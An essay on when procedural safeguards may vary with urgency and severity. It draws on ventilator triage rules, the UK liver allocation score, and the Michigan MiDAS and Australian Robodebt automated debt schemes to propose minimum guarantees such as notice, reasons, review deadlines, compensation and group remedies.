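Giving one appeal five minutes and another six hours of staff time means treating people unequally on purpose. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Procedure costs time and money.
2. The benefit of a procedure depends on what is at stake and on when the procedure takes place.
3. Decision-makers can tell urgent and grave cases from the others.
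4. Procedure should therefore vary with urgency and severity.

Hardly anyone denies that procedure takes up staff time and delays action. An employee who spends an hour reviewing a refused store card can't spend it on a lost lease, and a bank that calls every customer before blocking a transfer will let some thieves escape. But a shorter procedure can save less than it seems to, because uncorrected errors may lead to refunds and lawsuits. The claims about benefit and about sorting cases are easier to dispute.

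### A hearing as a sign of respect

In *Due Process in the Administrative State* (1985), the American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that a procedure's value doesn't depend only on what it achieves. He argued that people distinguish between losing and being treated unfairly, and that an office that decides about someone without listening to her fails to respect her as a person. He had earlier criticised the three-factor *Mathews* test for leaving this out. On this view, a hearing can be worthwhile even if it can't change the result, and a courier who did commit fraud could still object that nobody asked her about it. If respect is the reason for a hearing, the amount at stake also matters much less, because someone refused a $12 refund is as much a person as someone refused a pension.

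For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and about half of them again a year later. Those who had dealt with the police or the courts judged those authorities more by whether officials had seemed fair, polite and willing to listen than by whether they themselves had got what they wanted. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind and colleagues varied whether and when students could comment on the target for a task. Students who spoke before the experimenter set the target thought the procedure fairest, but those who could speak only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, still thought it fairer than those who couldn't speak at all. A later review may therefore keep part of the value of a hearing, although the students had much less to lose than a courier without an income.

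Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on Mashaw and Tyler to argue that accuracy alone won't make people accept automated decisions, and that people also need a credible review. Stewart similarly bases the case for access to evidence on fairness, not on proof that access changes results.

However, people's attitudes don't determine what they are owed. A polite hearing that never changes anything might make people content with bad decisions. Abiri gives a related warning that court-like appeals on online platforms can make moderation less arbitrary without justifying the company's power to moderate.

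Mashaw recognised that it is also hard to say how much procedure respect requires. Sometimes it is enough for a person to explain herself in two sentences on a form. The other people in the queue deserve respect too, and a full hearing about a $12 refund can make a patient wait longer for her appeal. The length and form of the hearing can vary, but respect seems to require that the organisation tell the person what it decided and why, and that somebody who could still change the decision consider her answer.

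### Who says that a case is urgent

The organisation that gains from speed is often the one that calls a case urgent, and people waiting for a review also have reasons to exaggerate. If nobody can sort cases reliably, should everyone get the same procedure?

Sorting appeals by urgency can reduce the total harm even if the sorting is inaccurate. Suppose 100 people appeal, of whom ten lose $100 a day and 90 lose $10 a day. If everyone waits ten days, they lose $19,000 in total. If the office answers the ten urgent cases after one day and the rest after 11, the average wait is the same but the total falls to $10,900. Even if the office recognises only five of the urgent cases and answers five ordinary ones early instead of the other five, the total is $15,400. Sorting stops reducing the total only if the office chooses no better than at random.

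Some offices may do worse than that, for example if they give priority to people who complain skilfully. The five people whose urgent cases the office missed now wait 11 days instead of ten, and in a busier month they might wait 40. A flexible procedure therefore needs a fixed outer limit, so that a person whose urgent case the office has wrongly classed as ordinary still gets an answer in time to help.

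It also helps if someone other than the institution applying the emergency rules declares the emergency. New York's plan for allocating ventilators in a pandemic leaves that to state authorities, not to each hospital, and its rules apply only while the shortage requires them.

### A ventilator in a pandemic

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) cover decisions that cannot wait for a long appeal or be undone. They are voluntary rules for a severe flu pandemic in which more patients need ventilators than hospitals can treat, and they are meant to save the most lives.

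A patient's own doctor first checks for conditions that would kill her almost immediately even with treatment. The doctor then calculates a SOFA score, which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six measures of organ function, such as blood oxygen and kidney function. A higher total means she is more likely to die. A triage officer or committee, who has no direct contact with the patient, uses these data to assign her a colour. Red patients have the highest priority for a ventilator, and yellow patients the next highest. Blue patients receive other care, and green patients don't currently need a ventilator. Staff calculate the score again after 48 and 120 hours, and a patient who hasn't improved enough can lose her ventilator to someone else. If staff can't separate two adults on clinical evidence, the hospital draws lots.

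A nurse could add up the points on paper, but the score influences the decision much as software would and can go wrong in the same ways. Suppose a laboratory swaps two blood samples and a patient's score rises from 5 to 9. According to *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020), that would move her from red to yellow. Someone can check the sample labels in minutes, before the hospital gives the ventilator to another patient.

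The guidelines from the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law allow bedside appeals only for procedural or technical errors. The task force gives the example of a decision to withdraw a ventilator without considering all the relevant clinical criteria. A family couldn't use a bedside appeal to argue that the score underestimates the patient's chances or that 48 hours is too short a trial. Those objections have to wait for a periodic review, in which a committee checks all decisions and looks for ways to improve later ones. An Ontario plan that the task force discusses suggests holding this review regularly, for example every day.

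The task force limits appeals partly because they take staff and time, which are scarce in a pandemic. It also reasons that so many patients would lose out that appeals could overwhelm the hospital, and that doctors might feel bound to contest every decision against their own patients. Members of the public in focus groups also concluded that it wouldn't be possible to review these decisions as they happen. But the task force admits that a later review may find an error only after the patient has died, so it kept the narrow appeal at the bedside.

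The task force's remaining reason is weaker. It thinks an appeal would rarely change a decision that follows the guidelines, because the criteria are purely clinical. That is true if a reviewer may check only whether staff followed the guidelines, but the guidelines themselves may be wrong, as COVID-19 soon showed. Han and Koch report that COVID-19 patients typically needed a ventilator for 10 to 14 days, so they advised against strict use of the 48-hour and 120-hour trials. A hospital that followed the original rule could have taken ventilators from patients who were recovering at a normal speed, and those patients would have had no technical error to appeal. By July 2020, no US state or hospital had officially had to ration ventilators by SOFA score, and nobody had validated the score for that purpose. *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed*, a later simulation,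 leaves open whether using the New York rules would improve overall survival.

Even so, the bedside is a poor place to argue about the rule. If one family persuades a tired doctor to extend the trial, another patient loses a ventilator without anyone speaking for her. A change to the rule would apply to both patients. It requires data from many cases and people with time to read them, so most of the argument has to happen before the emergency. During the emergency, the argument should go to a body that can change the rule for the next patients within days.

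New York's task force invited criticism in advance through 13 focus groups in 2011, but disability advocates still objected to the guidelines. The National Disability Rights Network's *Complaint* (2020), from a lawsuit filed that October, objects that a hospital might take the personal ventilator of someone who permanently depends on it and give it to a patient with a better score. Han and Koch acknowledge that the policy might keep such people away from hospitals, but defend it on the grounds that it treats everyone who needs a ventilator equally. A court can spend several months weighing that dispute, but the lawsuit came five years after the guidelines and seven months into the pandemic, and US courts often refuse to hear challenges from people whom a rule hasn't yet harmed. A state that limits appeals during an emergency should therefore let people challenge the rule beforehand without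 having to show that it has harmed someone.

### The UK's liver score

A donated liver has to reach a patient within hours, so a hospital can't hold a hearing about who should get it. But patients often wait months or years for a liver, so they have plenty of time to contest how the health service ranks them.

Since 2018, software in the UK has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by a Transplant Benefit Score. The software uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to predict how long the patient would live with the donor's liver and how long without a transplant. The score is the difference between the two. The model predicts survival only over the next five years, because its developers lacked longer data. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why this works against younger patients in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* A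 30-year-old who might gain 40 years from a transplant gets credit for less than five.

Researchers who modelled the score with data from Scottish patients found the following medians, in days.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients scored almost twice as high, although the two groups were equally ill by the usual measures. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

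The score has a reasonable defence. Someone with 263 days left needs a liver sooner than someone with 861, and the younger patient may still get a liver later. Deaths on the waiting list also fell after the scheme began. But the old scheme was regional and also used a different formula, so the fall in deaths doesn't show that the five-year limit is right. Younger patients may also get much sicker while they wait. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, one patient describes waiting more than three years and becoming too ill to work.

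Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, discovered by accident that the score existed. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She learned how it treated people like her from an online calculator that a surgeon's team had built. Her doctors couldn't override the score and she couldn't appeal.

The UK does let doctors appeal a related decision. Since 2011, a national panel has heard appeals for patients who don't meet the criteria for joining the waiting list, and it approved 128 of 149 in its first ten years. The panel doesn't decide who comes first on the list. In the most urgent cases, the transplant centres have to answer within 12 hours, so experts can review a life-and-death decision quickly.

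In the United States, doctors can also challenge the ranking. OPTN's *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* describes a board that can give a patient a different score if the calculated one understates how urgently she needs a transplant. Reviewers take about four days on average, according to *18 Month Impact of the National Liver Review Board*. OPTN's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* refers to a separate team for appeals.

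An appeal like that would help a patient with an unusual illness, but it is a clumsy remedy for the five-year limit. Each successful appeal moves one patient up and others down, and if nearly everyone under 45 needs an exception, the health service should change the score. A patient group objected to the limit through the official channel in 2015, three years before the scheme started, and its objection was specific and largely correct. The health service kept the limit anyway, even when it revised the score in 2022 to stop it from disadvantaging cancer patients.

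So early consultation is not enough unless someone has to answer the objections and test them again once the system is running. In its September 2025 *NLOS* statement, PSC Support welcomed a draft official review that recommended an immediate appeals process, a calculator for patients and an end to using age as an unadjusted factor. It also complained that the health service still hadn't carried out some agreed changes after more than five years. Ten years after the patients' warning, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation.

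### Michigan's fraud software

Errors in a rule can also spread through thousands of smaller decisions that are not urgent. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a new computer system, MiDAS, to decide fraud cases. The system accused people automatically, and the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked its conclusions before it imposed large fines, according to Bridge Michigan.

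Claimants said in a federal lawsuit that MiDAS spread their wages evenly over each quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job. The software would attribute about $460 to each week, including the seven for which she truthfully reported no earnings, and then treat those reports as fraud.

By August 2015, MiDAS had accused about 40,000 people of fraud, according to news reports in the AI Incident Database. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that 93% of the findings no human had reviewed were wrong. The state re-examined the cases itself, so this figure, unlike an overturn rate, doesn't depend on who appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a review of about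 28,000 fraud cases from the same period. The agency had reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed that year. Employees were probably involved in many of these cases, which would explain the lower rate, but an agency that is wrong nearly half the time still shouldn't be accusing people of fraud.

Appeals didn't stop this. The system looked back six years, so many of the people it accused had long since stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked the online accounts where the agency sent its questions. Some learned of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline for an ordinary appeal had passed. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* reports that claimants saw virtually no way to fight the accusations. A successful appeal cleared only the person who brought it.

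A group lawsuit that began in 2015 took more than eight years. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled on when the time limit for suing started. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022), that ruling limited claims to people from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015, although the system had been running for 17 months by then. In 2022 the court held that they could claim money for the harm they suffered, as Michigan Public (2022) reports, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. The settlement received final approval in January 2024, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

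About 3,000 people share that money, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). That is roughly $6,700 each before legal fees, which is more than the state wrongly took from them. Many others received only refunds. A refund doesn't restore a home lost to foreclosure, and Democrats in the state legislature said some families had lost theirs.

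### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015, its welfare department compared the income people had reported every fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight. A student who earned A$13,000 in half a year of work and received benefits for the other half seemed to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. She had to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

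Under this scheme, known as Robodebt, the Australian government claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average demand was about A$4,100. These debts had no legal basis because averaging a person's income can't prove what they earned in a particular fortnight.

Individual appeals revealed this early. In March 2017, and again in later cases, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging didn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed these rulings nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't easily use them. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. The government conceded in another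 case that November, 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

The department gave way to each person who fought. This corrected the errors they challenged but avoided a ruling that would have covered everyone, so the department could keep collecting from people who didn't fight. In 2020 the government announced refunds. A group lawsuit then added A$112 million in compensation, or less than A$300 for each person who had paid. In 2023 a royal commission, a powerful kind of public inquiry, condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

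Nothing was urgent in either scheme, so neither is a good example of urgency overriding procedure. The agencies had paid the money months or years earlier and could have asked about it first. The argument for flexible procedures, applied honestly, would have required prior review. The problem was that the agencies treated each case as small and routine, and nobody else assessed the software that produced them all.

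A regular check would have taken little staff time. Michigan could have reviewed 50 randomly chosen accusations each month, at two hours each, in 100 hours. At an error rate of 93%, about 46 of the first 50 would have been wrong. Even if only one accusation in ten had been wrong, the chance of finding no error among 50 would have been about 0.5%. The agency could have stopped the software in its second month without waiting for an appeal.

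### A candidate minimum

After these tests, the argument for flexible procedures still justifies varying how long a review takes and how thorough it is. It doesn't justify removing the procedure entirely, because people are owed an answer, organisations misjudge urgency and appeals miss shared errors. Eight guarantees address these problems. They can take very different forms, for example in the appeals of a suspended courier and a patient about to lose her ventilator.

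| Guarantee | Suspended courier | Patient about to lose a ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Notice as soon as it is safe | A message when the suspension starts | A conversation with her or her family before withdrawal |
| Reasons | "Two devices within one hour" | Her scores and the rule applied |
| A reachable reviewer | An employee on duty by the morning | A second doctor who checks for technical errors |
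| A fixed deadline | 24 hours | Before staff remove the ventilator |
| Proof of urgency by the decision-maker | Evidence that a theft is likely | The state's declaration of a shortage |
| Automatic expiry or review | The suspension lapses unless an employee confirms it | A committee reviews every decision daily |
| Compensation | Lost pay and late fees | A payment to the family from a common fund |
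| A group remedy | The platform reopens every account with the same error | The state changes the rule and hospitals recheck current patients |

People need notice of a decision to use the other guarantees. It must come "as soon as it is safe", so a bank may block a transfer first but must tell the customer straight afterwards. Notice also has to reach the person, so an agency that gets no reply through an old online account should write or phone before it treats their silence as an admission. People mostly accept this guarantee in principle but disagree about secret investigations, where even a late notice could warn a suspect's associates.

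Reasons have to be specific enough for the person to answer. A platform can name the two devices and keep its threshold secret, which addresses the common objection that reasons help thieves. The liver patients needed more, because they were contesting the score itself. A public calculator suits a transplant list much better than a fraud model, because patients can't easily fake their blood tests.

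A reviewer is reachable if the affected person can contact them before the loss occurs and the reviewer can at least pause the decision. This is harder for small companies. A shop with three employees can't keep a reviewer on duty at night, though it could share one with other shops or avoid automatic decisions that take effect at night. Companies and consumer groups also disagree about whether minor refusals need a reviewer at all, though a quick check would often be enough.

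The deadline should be a maximum that urgent cases can shorten. Opponents of a deadline fear that overworked staff will reject appeals just to finish on time, and this is a real risk if a late answer harms only the office's statistics. It helps to lift the suspension when the office misses the deadline, much as a missed deadline ends a claim in YouTube's Content ID, and to require a specific reason for each rejection.

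Whoever claims an emergency should have to prove it, but this is difficult when there are many decisions. A bank that blocks thousands of transfers can't argue each case separately. It could instead show that, for a whole category of transfers, stolen money usually leaves within the hour. It should show this again regularly, because it can keep blocking transfers out of habit after the emergency has passed. The four tests for an emergency would apply first to the category, and then to a particular customer's case if she objects.

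Automatic expiry helps people who never appeal, but it is disputed because an understaffed office might release real thieves along with honest couriers. Automatic review is better where release would be dangerous. If there are too many cases to review, the office should check a random sample and publish the error rate. The sample helps most people outside it only once someone acts on the result, so the organisation should have to stop using the software and reopen earlier cases if the error rate exceeds a limit fixed in advance.

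### Compensation and group remedies

Compensation is probably the most disputed item. Supporters can argue that it is unfair for a wrongly suspended courier to lose income to a measure that protects everyone else, even if the platform acted reasonably. Having to pay also tests whether acting first was worth it. Suppose a platform blocks 100 accounts overnight, and each stolen account would otherwise cost the platform $320. If 70 are stolen, the blocks save $22,400, and paying each of the 30 honest couriers $100 for lost work costs $3,000. If only five are stolen, the blocks save $1,600 but compensation costs $9,500, so a platform that had to pay it would look for a gentler measure.

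Opponents reply that liability makes people defensive. Reviewers might uphold wrong suspensions to protect the budget, so they shouldn't be responsible for that budget. Doctors might refuse to apply triage rules at all, which is why the New York task force wanted legal protection for staff who follow them in good faith. It also listed compensation pools among the alternatives. A pool could pay a family after a technical error without proof that a doctor was at fault.

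The incentive is weaker for public agencies, because taxpayers provide the money, often years after the responsible officials have left. Compensation is still worth paying because it helps the people harmed. A fixed daily amount, with the option of proving a larger loss, would spare most of them a second dispute over how much they lost. It is less clear whether an organisation should pay for every error or only for careless ones. The case for paying regardless of fault is strong when someone loses income, but an apology is probably enough when a store card arrives two weeks late.

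A group remedy extends a correction to everyone affected by the same error. When a reviewer finds a fault that could affect others, the organisation should have to search for similar cases, correct them and tell the people affected, whether or not they complained. In Australia, such a duty would have required a review of the whole scheme after Carney's first ruling. Abiri similarly calls for remedies that fix both outcomes and rules. An outside body needs the power to order the search, because an organisation that profits from the error has little reason to search thoroughly.

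Companies and agencies object to reopening thousands of closed cases, and other people now rely on some of those decisions. A landlord can't give a wrongly refused tenant a flat where another family already lives, and a hospital can't take back a transplanted liver. In those cases the remedy has to be compensation and a better rule for future cases. Time limits are also necessary, since records disappear and organisations need to close their accounts. But the limits should start when people can reasonably discover the shared error. In Michigan, the limit started when the state took each person's money, and it had run out for many of them before anyone sued.
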